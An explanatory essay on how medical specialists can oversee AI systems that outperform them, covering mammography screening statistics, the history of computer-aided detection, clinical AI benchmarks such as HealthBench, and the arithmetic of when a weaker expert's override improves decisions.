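# How experts can supervise AI that outperforms them in their own field

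## What changes when the system under supervision is better than its supervisor?

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks a system's outputs or record and can correct or stop it. In medicine, that person is usually a specialist in the task. Radiologists check software that reads scans, and pathologists check software that reads tissue slides. This arrangement developed when the software was worse at the task than the specialist. AI systems now match or beat specialists at some of these tasks, including reading screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) and diagnosing from a written case record, so it is no longer obvious how useful the specialist's check is.

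Suppose a radiologist is reviewing a screening mammogram that an AI has marked clear. She sees a faint density that would normally make her recall the patient for further tests, but she knows that the AI was right more often than she was over several thousand earlier mammograms. The report cannot go out without her signature. She can approve the AI's result, in which case her review has no effect on the outcome, or she can recall the patient and trust her own judgment over that of the more accurate reader.

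Supervisors are usually better at the task than the people they supervise. A senior radiologist who checks a trainee's report could have written it herself, so when they disagree, the trainee is more likely to be wrong. When she checks an AI that outperforms her, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for oversight in which overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. The radiologist has the control, but it is hard to know whether she understands enough on the mammograms where she and the AI disagree.

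A supervisor can sometimes check work that the system does better. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, even someone who could never have solved it. But there is no similar check for a mammogram marked clear, and evidence that the reading was wrong may not come until a lump appears months later.

### What "right more often" means

To score either reader, someone has to fix a reference standard, the answer that counts as true. It can be a biopsy result, later follow-up or the verdict of a panel. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, used follow-up. They took 625,625 digital screening mammograms from American practices and counted a cancer wherever doctors diagnosed one within 12 months, or before the woman's next screen if that came sooner. Rounded to whole women, their results for 1,000 screens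 come out roughly like this:

| | Reader recalls her | Reader clears her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has breast cancer | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Does not | 85 | 910 | 995 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, here four out of five, rounded from the 85 to 87% that Lehman and colleagues reported. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, here 910 out of 995, or about 91.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 4 out of 89, or under 5%. So about 21 of every 22 women whom this reader recalls do not have cancer. The one woman with cancer whom the reader clears has an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due.

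The table shows how "right more often" can mislead. This reader gives the correct answer 914 times in 1,000, but a program that cleared every woman without looking at an image would be correct 995 times and find no cancers. A claim that an AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist therefore needs to include both sensitivity and specificity. Either the AI is higher on one and equal on the other, or the claim must state how many false alarms one extra detected cancer is worth.

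The same arithmetic shows how requiring the radiologist to check the AI's readings before signing off can lead to unneeded recalls. Suppose the AI performs exactly like the reader in the table, and she rereads the 911 mammograms it cleared. One of them is from a woman with cancer, which may not be visible. If the radiologist raises false alarms at her usual rate, she will recall nearly 80 healthy women to find, at best, that one cancer. A more sensitive AI would leave her fewer cancers to find without reducing her false alarms. This model is crude because mammograms that look clear to the software probably look clear to her too, which would reduce her false alarms, and because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unneeded recall.

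A system that outperforms its supervisor on average can still make serious errors in individual cases. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI program on two sets of mammograms from 204 women with breast cancer, one taken at diagnosis and one at an earlier visit. On the earlier images, the program had a sensitivity of 67.2%, although two radiologists who reviewed them again could see no sign of cancer in 137 of the 204 cases. On the images from the time of diagnosis, the same program missed about 15% of the cancers. The software is several years old, so its exact rates matter little now. But even if a program's average accuracy is superhuman, a radiologist can't tell from that average whether it has misread the mammogram in front of her.

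### From computer-aided detection to Hinton's prediction

Radiologists have worked with software that reads mammograms since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first program for computer-aided detection (CAD), the ImageChecker M1000. The review *Expanding Horizons* describes how it worked. A laser scanner turned the film into a digital image. One algorithm then looked for calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set threshold, and another looked for masses, larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. Processing the four views of a standard screening exam took about six minutes. CAD programs marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about each one.

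CAD already outperformed its supervisors in the narrow sense that commercial programs working alone had consistently higher sensitivity than radiologists on test sets with an unusually high share of cancers, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. But the programs also raised many false alarms. In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, the software marked 10 of 11 cancers that the original readers had missed, but also marked 73 of 89 mammograms from women without cancer. Nineteen radiologists then read the set with and without the marks. With them, they identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%.

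Payment drove the adoption of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography before evidence had settled whether it helped. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD on under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Lehman and colleagues later found no benefit. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity hardly differed, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens either way. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, at 83.3% against 89.6%. The study was observational, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that subgroup. One possible mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. Here, radiologists might pass over a visible lesion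 because the software had not marked it.

A rough calculation by Lehman and colleagues is perhaps more telling than the averages. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To act on that one correct mark, the radiologist has to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. The software supplied sensitivity but relied on the radiologist for specificity. Newer programs draw the same complaint. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true findings from the false.

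By then deep learning, a different kind of software that trains large neural networks on examples, had changed expectations by making rapid progress on images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which is useful because a forecast about reading images can come true even if the advice to stop training radiologists turns out badly.

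The advice turned out badly. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade and that hospitals cannot fill their vacancies. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. This is partly because caseloads rose by a quarter between 2018 and early 2025, and partly because reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also advise other physicians and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one such task, doctors spend more time on the rest.

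Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The thriving job market cannot prove that he was wrong about the machines as well, though critics often cite it as proof. A hospital can be short of radiologists while its software reads mammograms better than they do, and that combination makes the supervision problem pressing.

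### Where the human can stand

The radiologist with the unsigned report must approve each decision before it takes effect. A hospital could instead let the AI act alone on most cases and have her monitor it, stepping in on exceptions such as mammograms that the software flags as uncertain. Or it could have her review aggregate performance rather than individual cases, tracking error and recall rates over weeks or months, with the power to retrain, adjust or withdraw the system. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI's report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy. They expect a hospital to need both, along with compliance staff who enforce the rules.

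These positions require different abilities. If the radiologist approves each decision, she improves on the AI only if she is right more often than it is when they disagree. If she handles exceptions, she has to be better than the AI only on those, but someone or something must first pick them out correctly, and she will never see the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. She can review aggregate results without reading mammograms better than the AI, but she needs a trustworthy reference standard and many cases. If the software began to miss two cancers per 1,000 screens instead of one, a clinic would need roughly 10,000 screens, plus follow-up time, to distinguish the change from chance. By then, about ten more women would have been wrongly given the all-clear.

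Until 2026, screening programmes had a radiologist read every mammogram, and in Europe usually two (double reading). In September of that year, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* explains that the AI reports only the exams it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads each of the others. A monitoring system sets the software's operating point at each site, in effect the confidence level required to clear a mammogram, and tracks daily performance and changes in the X-ray equipment. The scheme could greatly reduce radiologists' reading, since Vara puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97%, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for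 AI that clears mammograms alone*, although the software will not class all of those as clearly normal. Where a programme adopts the scheme, a mammogram like the one in the opening case could be reported without the radiologist having to decide whether to sign it. In the United States she still signs for now, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read.

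### The dispute over clinician review

Most of the profession holds that AI should support and the clinician should decide. In a typical statement of this view, *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) calls for technologies that "make good doctors even better" and rejects replacement as a goal. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). There are good reasons for this view. A clinician knows things about the patient that are not in the image, and nobody has worked out how to hold software responsible for a missed diagnosis.

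Toro-Tobon nevertheless calls the policy flawed, because it rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. His example reverses the mammogram case. An endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she is liable if the algorithm proves correct. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce the review to a cursory approval, making the oversight symbolic.

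Critics of this kind mostly want to fix human oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, for example, names four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Meeting these conditions would make a hospital safer, but the radiologist in the opening case could meet all four and still be wrong more often than the software she overrules.

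*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone outperformed physicians using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. These results contradict what specialists in medical computing call the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. The article notes that the tests do not cover the breadth of clinical practice and that many of the physicians had never used an advanced generative system before. Training might close some of the gap.

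People also disagree about this in mammography. Two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania, William Boonn and Woojin Kim, said in autumn 2026 that they want AI to do the paperwork while a human still reads the images. The physician Blackstone (2026) replies in *AI Reads First* that this division of labour is backwards, because "paperwork never missed a cancer" and human readers have. Her argument holds only if the AI reads images better than the people it would replace.

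## How can anyone tell that a system outperforms experts?

Experts usually write the reference standard, or answer key, used to compare an AI with a radiologist. This limits what the test can detect, because when the AI correctly finds something the experts missed, the grader marks it as an error.

Suppose a radiologist labels 100 scans as cancer or no cancer and gets ten wrong, and her labels are then used as the answer key. An AI makes only two errors on the same scans, both on scans she labelled correctly. It disagrees with the key on twelve scans, so it scores 88%. A colleague who trained in the same department makes ten errors, six of which are also hers. He disagrees with the key on eight scans, so he scores 92%, higher than the AI, even though he was right on 90 scans and the AI was right on 98.

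Some test designers accept this limit. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes one such test, SCT-Bench. Its 750 questions ask how a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment, and graders compare each answer with the spread of answers from an expert panel. A model can earn a top score by agreeing with the panel, but the test cannot show that a model's judgment is better than the panel's. In theoretical physics, graders can check an answer by redoing the calculation, which they cannot do for the reading of a mammogram. On one recent set of physics problems, several answers that graders had marked wrong turned out to be right.

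### Better answer keys

A better answer key draws on information that neither the doctor nor the AI had when they answered. For a suspicious lump, that usually means a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. But doctors biopsy only patients whom someone already suspects of having cancer. If the AI correctly flags a scan and the radiologist overrules it, nobody takes a sample, and the AI's answer may count as a false alarm. Biopsies can also be wrong, because the needle sometimes misses the tumour and the pathologist, who is also an expert interpreting an image, can misread the sample.

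Follow-up over time covers the patients who had no biopsy. Lehman and colleagues used a window of up to 12 months. The length of the window matters because a cancer that surfaces after eleven months may have been too small to see on the day of the scan, while a slow-growing one that the AI correctly flagged may not surface for years. Follow-up also takes so long that the software may be out of date before the results arrive. The most convincing version is a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without AI and compares their outcomes, as the Swedish MASAI trial did with interval cancers, although such a trial tests the AI and its human readers together.

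Many medical questions, such as which drug to start, can't be settled by a tissue sample or a later event, so researchers ask a panel of experts. Pooling the panellists' opinions cancels the errors they make independently but not the errors they share, which are the ones that matter if the AI is more accurate than the profession as a whole. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that, according to the computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues, tests based on physicians' knowledge also leave out what nurses and other staff know.

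Researchers can also hide from the graders whether a doctor or a machine wrote each answer. This blinding removes prejudice for or against the machine, but it doesn't improve the graders' judgment. They may still reject a correct diagnosis that they would never have thought of, or accept a wrong answer because it is fluent.

### The emergency-room comparison

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April, combined several of these methods. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, two versions of a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and answers in text), in six experiments:

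| Task | Cases | Answer key | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 143 | Published diagnosis | Listed it in 78.3% | Lower, on 101 shared cases |
| Written reasoning about virtual patients | 20, in four stages | Ten-point scale | Perfect on 78 of 80 | Perfect on 28 of 80 |
| Management decisions | 5 | Checklist from 25 experts | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnostic reasoning on unpublished cases | 6 | Physicians' scoring guide | 97% | 74% |
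| Estimating probabilities | 5 | Panel using published estimates | Similar to the older GPT-4 | Much wider spread |
| Emergency patients at triage | 76 | True diagnosis, blinded graders | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

The puzzles come from a long-running series of difficult real cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes the final diagnosis, so the answer key doesn't depend only on the graders' opinion. But the model may have seen the published cases in its training data, so Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training ended. It scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

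The emergency experiment used 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the written record at three points: on arrival, after a physician's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess the source, one chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. On arrival, the model's list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, when the record contained much more information, the model's list met that standard for 62 patients and the physicians' lists for 60 and 53.

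### Objections to the result

The most widely noticed result was the model's 89% against doctors' 34% on management decisions. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd argues that this gap mostly reflects the length of the answers. One question, about a patient with unintended weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for needless or wrong tests. Ordering an abdominal scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who orders only the three tests that matter will therefore score lower than a model that lists everything.

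The objection has merit, but it probably does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 is also a language model and scored only 42% on the same cases. It is hard to say how much of the rest comes from length, because the physicians had answered the questions for an earlier study with different graders. Five of the six experiments reuse human scores in this way. The emergency experiment avoids both problems, because the physicians and the model assessed the same patients and could each list at most five diagnoses. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists a 2026 study by Ferber and colleagues in which AI agents reached 87.8% accuracy on emergency records and ten physicians reached 78.1%, although only eight diagnoses were possible.

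Even so, the emergency result rests on two specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. At admission, the better of them trailed the model by two patients out of 76. allenlimd reads the narrowing gap as a sign that the model's advantage fades as information accumulates. Fuller records may also make most cases easier for everyone, leaving less room for a difference.

Supervisors need evidence on the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but Brodeur and colleagues found no clear advantage for the model on these. In the virtual-patient experiment, the model listed a median of 92% of them at triage, which was not significantly more than attending physicians, trainees or GPT-4. With only 16 to 18 responses in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real difference. NOHARM, a 2025 test of 31 models on 100 real consultations, found potential for severe harm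 in up to 22.2% of cases, and safety correlated only moderately with scores on other medical tests.

Other critics point to what the written record leaves out. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London notes that the model had no scans, no heart tracings and "no patient in front of you". Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey adds that it gave second opinions and made no decisions in real time. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, largely agrees. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at integrating information a physician has gathered and "not at all good" at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient. The physician who examines the patient and writes the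 record has already done part of the diagnosis.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study doesn't analyze where the model fails, or for which patients. This gap matters more for supervision, because if the model's errors cluster among elderly patients or people who speak little English, a physician who knew this could concentrate her checks on them.

The *Science* paper is more restrained than its preprint. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The final version drops "superhuman" from the title and acknowledges that o1 did not always improve on earlier models. But by December 2026, o1 is about two years old. OpenAI reports a score of 41.8 for o1 on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, and 67.2 for GPT-5,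 from 2025. The objections about what the tests measure apply to any model, but others, such as the narrow lead at admission, may apply only to o1.

### HealthBench and the value of an edit

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. The company worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to assemble 5,000 realistic health conversations and some 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and it agreed with physicians' judgements about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

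OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions themselves, either from scratch or by editing a model's answer. When editing, they improved answers from the September 2024 models but could not improve those from the April 2025 models. DHInsights reports that the physicians' responses were by then not significantly better than the models' own.

These results bear on supervision because a physician who may change anything in the AI's draft has the same job as a radiologist who must sign the AI's report. The physicians' edits raised the average score in September 2024 but made no measurable difference seven months later. Some of the later edits may still have been valuable, with harmful ones offsetting them in the average. OpenAI also acknowledges that physicians don't normally write chat replies, so the format may suit the models better.

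Physicians scored lower than a model even though physicians wrote the test's criteria, probably because listing what a good answer should contain, with time and colleagues to help, is easier than producing one alone. A model can beat individual doctors by covering more of what doctors as a group ask for, but it gets no credit for knowing something that none of them put in the criteria.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. About a third come from physicians deliberately trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI gave extra weight to the hardest conversations. This selection should, if anything, have favoured the physicians. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4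 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Newer models are further ahead of the physicians. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 63.4 for that model, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores are adjusted for length, which partly answers the complaint about long lists.

OpenAI built both tests, and its own models do the grading. It also ran the comparison reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), in which a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers by other physicians. OpenAI does not state whether the panel knew which answers came from the model.

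Outsiders have since repeated part of the work. The InclusionMed Collaboration, in *InclusionMed* (2026), ran eight current models on the original HealthBench and dropped it because the scores were too close to tell the models apart. It kept HealthBench Professional and broke the results down by type of task. The ten best models had a median score of 69.1 on communicating with patients and 55.5 on clinical decisions. On safety and ethics their median was 48.8, and individual models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. The collaboration tested no physicians, so these figures don't show whether doctors are weak in the same areas.

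The collaboration also wrote a diagnostic test in which listing many diagnoses is risky, because an answer counts only if the main diagnosis is correct and the case supports every additional one. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score across this test and HealthBench Professional, at 58.7.

None of these scores measures what happens to a patient. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* warns against assuming that better steps mean better care. It cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

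### General-purpose models and medical images

The evidence is weaker for images. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (CRASH Lab, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro was the first general-purpose model to beat radiology trainees on the exam, a set of deliberately difficult cases from Ashoka University in India. The model scored 51%, trainees 45% and board-certified radiologists 83%. The best model two months earlier had scored 30%, so the gap between models and board-certified radiologists may close.

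In 2026 the imaging company Harrison.ai gave GPT-5.4 mock cases modelled on the British radiology fellowship exam. The company reports in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that GPT-5.4 scored 44, against a pass mark of 73.2, and that its own specialised model scored 86.5. Harrison.ai has an obvious interest in that result, but the result fits the pattern at Ashoka.

In a second version of the Ashoka test, each model also rates its confidence and can answer "I don't know". Across 200 cases, many of the 16 models gave wrong findings with full confidence (The Decoder, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*). A radiologist who reviews only the cases a model marks as uncertain would not see those errors.

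General-purpose models do better when compared with generalists. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a 2026 study by Saab and colleagues in which patient-actors consulted either Gemini 2.0 Flash or one of 19 primary care physicians, and shared skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents. The model's top three diagnoses included the correct one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the physicians. The study did not test dermatologists or cardiologists. The model could therefore outperform the family doctor who checks its work and still be worse than the specialist she would refer the patient to.

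## When does a weaker expert's check improve a stronger system's decisions?

A check changes a decision only when the expert overrules the system, so only the cases she overrules can affect accuracy.

### The break-even point

When a radiologist and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a patient after a mammogram, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the radiologist overrules the AI in *n* cases and is right in a share *q* of them. She corrects *qn* errors and introduces (1 − *q*)*n* new ones, so the number of correct decisions changes by *n*(2*q* − 1). If misses and false alarms are equally bad, overruling therefore helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrules. This condition doesn't include her overall accuracy or the AI's, although both affect how hard it is to meet.

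Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad in medicine. Let *M* be the harm of a miss, *F* the harm of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the patient has the disease, given everything the radiologist knows, including the AI's answer. If the AI has cleared the patient, recalling her avoids an expected harm of *pM* and adds an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Recalling is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

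If the AI has flagged the patient, the radiologist should overrule it only when *p* is below the same value. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from recommendations on chest X-rays that radiologists typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. That puts the threshold at one third. A radiologist with these values can overrule an "all clear" if her chance of being right is just over one in three, but needs a chance above two in three to dismiss a finding.

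In screening, the threshold can be far lower. In the earlier example, a radiologist reread the mammograms an AI had cleared and was wrong almost every time she overruled it. Her check would still be worthwhile if one missed cancer did more harm than 80 unneeded recalls.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an expert in 85%. Their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to err on a case the AI gets wrong than on any other. On average, the cases divide like this:

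| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

They disagree on 185 cases, and the expert is right in 42.5 of them, or 23%. If she overrules the AI every time they disagree, 850 decisions are correct, compared with 950 if she never overrules it. An arbitrator who could always tell which was right would get 992.5. The expert's check could therefore add up to 42.5 correct decisions if she overrules the AI only when it is wrong, or lose 100 if she overrules it at every disagreement.

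Her only evidence is how sure she feels. When she and the system disagree, the odds start at 142.5 to 42.5 against her, or 3.35 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overruling the system when she feels sure improves decisions only if she feels sure more than 3.35 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

Suppose she overrules the system only when she feels sure, which happens in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong. She then corrects 25.5 errors and adds about 14, for a total of 961 correct decisions. If she instead feels sure in 30% of the disagreements where she is wrong, she adds about 43 errors and the total falls to 933. Her check then does harm, even though she still feels sure twice as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

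When errors are independent, the required factor is the AI's odds of being right (19 to 1 here) divided by the expert's (5.67 to 1). If the AI's accuracy improved to 99% and the expert's stayed at 85%, the factor would rise to 17.5.

Independence is a generous assumption, because a faint tumour on an image is hard for any reader to see. The next table keeps both accuracies fixed and varies how many of the AI's 50 errors the expert gets right.

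| Expert right on | Disagreements | Share she wins | Best possible total | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 AI errors | 200 | 25% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 42.5 (independent) | 185 | 23% | 992.5 | 3.35 |
| 25 | 150 | 17% | 975 | 5 |
| None | 100 | 0% | 950 | No factor is enough |

Even an expert who is right on every case the AI gets wrong is mistaken in three out of four disagreements, because she makes 150 errors on cases the AI gets right. In the third row, a fairly modest correlation between their errors (about 0.22) removes over 40% of the gain that perfect arbitration could produce.

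Disagreements also become rarer as the expert's errors overlap more with the system's. Radiologists who seldom disagree with their hospital's software may be missing the same cancers it misses, so a low disagreement rate doesn't show that the readings are accurate.

### Testing whether experts know something the algorithm does not

The expert is most likely to beat these odds when her confidence rests on information the AI lacks, such as a conversation with the patient. Comparing her accuracy with the AI's can't show whether she has such information, because she may have it and still use it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether experts have such information in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023).

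Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who arrived with gastrointestinal bleeding at the emergency departments of three hospitals. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. Physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Their decisions had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for items such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have given a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%, and raised overall accuracy from 55% to 60%.

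The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine of the score's inputs. For each pair, there is a 50% chance that the physicians' decisions for the two patients are swapped. The test then counts the errors across the whole shuffled set and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. If physicians know nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, their real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones.

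The physicians did much better than chance. Among 1,000 identical pairs of patients, swapping the two decisions changed the number of errors in only 44, because in the rest the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home, compared with about 22 expected by chance. They were clearly using information that the score omits. This might include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding and may not be in the patient's record.

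This result shows only that no algorithm limited to those nine inputs could replace everything the physicians know. It doesn't show that they should overrule the score, and an algorithm with more inputs might capture the missing information. The evidence could also be circular, because a decision to admit a patient could lead to the urgent treatment that counts as proof the decision was right. Alur and colleagues argue that this risk is small here because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment.

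An expert can pass the test and still make decisions worse by overruling the AI. The expert in the worked example would pass, given enough cases, because she is right on most of the AI's errors. But she would lose 100 correct decisions if she overruled the AI every time she disagreed with it.

Exact matching also fails for images, since no two mammograms are identical. A hospital could instead pair patients who received the same score from the AI, which Alur and colleagues' framework allows. The hospital would then learn whether its radiologists add anything to that particular AI.

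### What radiologists did with a better reader's opinion

Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists who had both extra information and the opinion of a more accurate reader, an AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI, a 2019 academic program called CheXpert, received only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality. Accuracy here means closeness to the opinion of a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital.

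The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the chance that a reader gives a patient with the abnormality a higher probability than a patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88. Complementarity was therefore possible, meaning that expert and AI together could do better than either alone.

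Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the reference standard. The AI's predictions brought no improvement on average, although the radiologists clearly paid attention to them, because the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. It hurt when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist would have been confident without the AI that nothing was there. More evidence can't make someone who weighs it correctly do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the two opinions badly.

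Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. One is under-reliance, or giving the AI less weight than its accuracy warrants. In their model, a radiologist who updates correctly gives a weight of 1 both to her own evidence and to whatever the AI adds. The radiologists they studied gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. By itself, this error would waste some of the AI's value but never make its advice harmful, because the radiologist would adjust her judgment in the right direction, but too little.

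The harm comes from double counting. Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a haze on the X-ray and puts the chance at 30%, then sees that the AI's estimate is also 30%. If both estimates are based on the same haze, the AI's adds no information and she should stay at 30%. But if she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is three times the base rate. Giving the AI's estimate full weight would bring hers to 62%. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would bring it to about 40%, which is still too high.

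In 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI's answer as independent would push the radiologist in the wrong direction. The AI's advice did make the radiologists less accurate in those readings, which under-reliance alone can't explain. The experiment doesn't establish what the radiologists were thinking, but a model with both errors fits their answers better than one with only under-reliance.

Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues would assign most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to both together. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the results of the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the prediction, counting $10 for each human reading. When the AI is confident that an abnormality is absent, it does better alone than an assisted radiologist does, and it costs nothing to run. When the AI is unsure, a radiologist does better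 than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes the radiologist's decisions worse.

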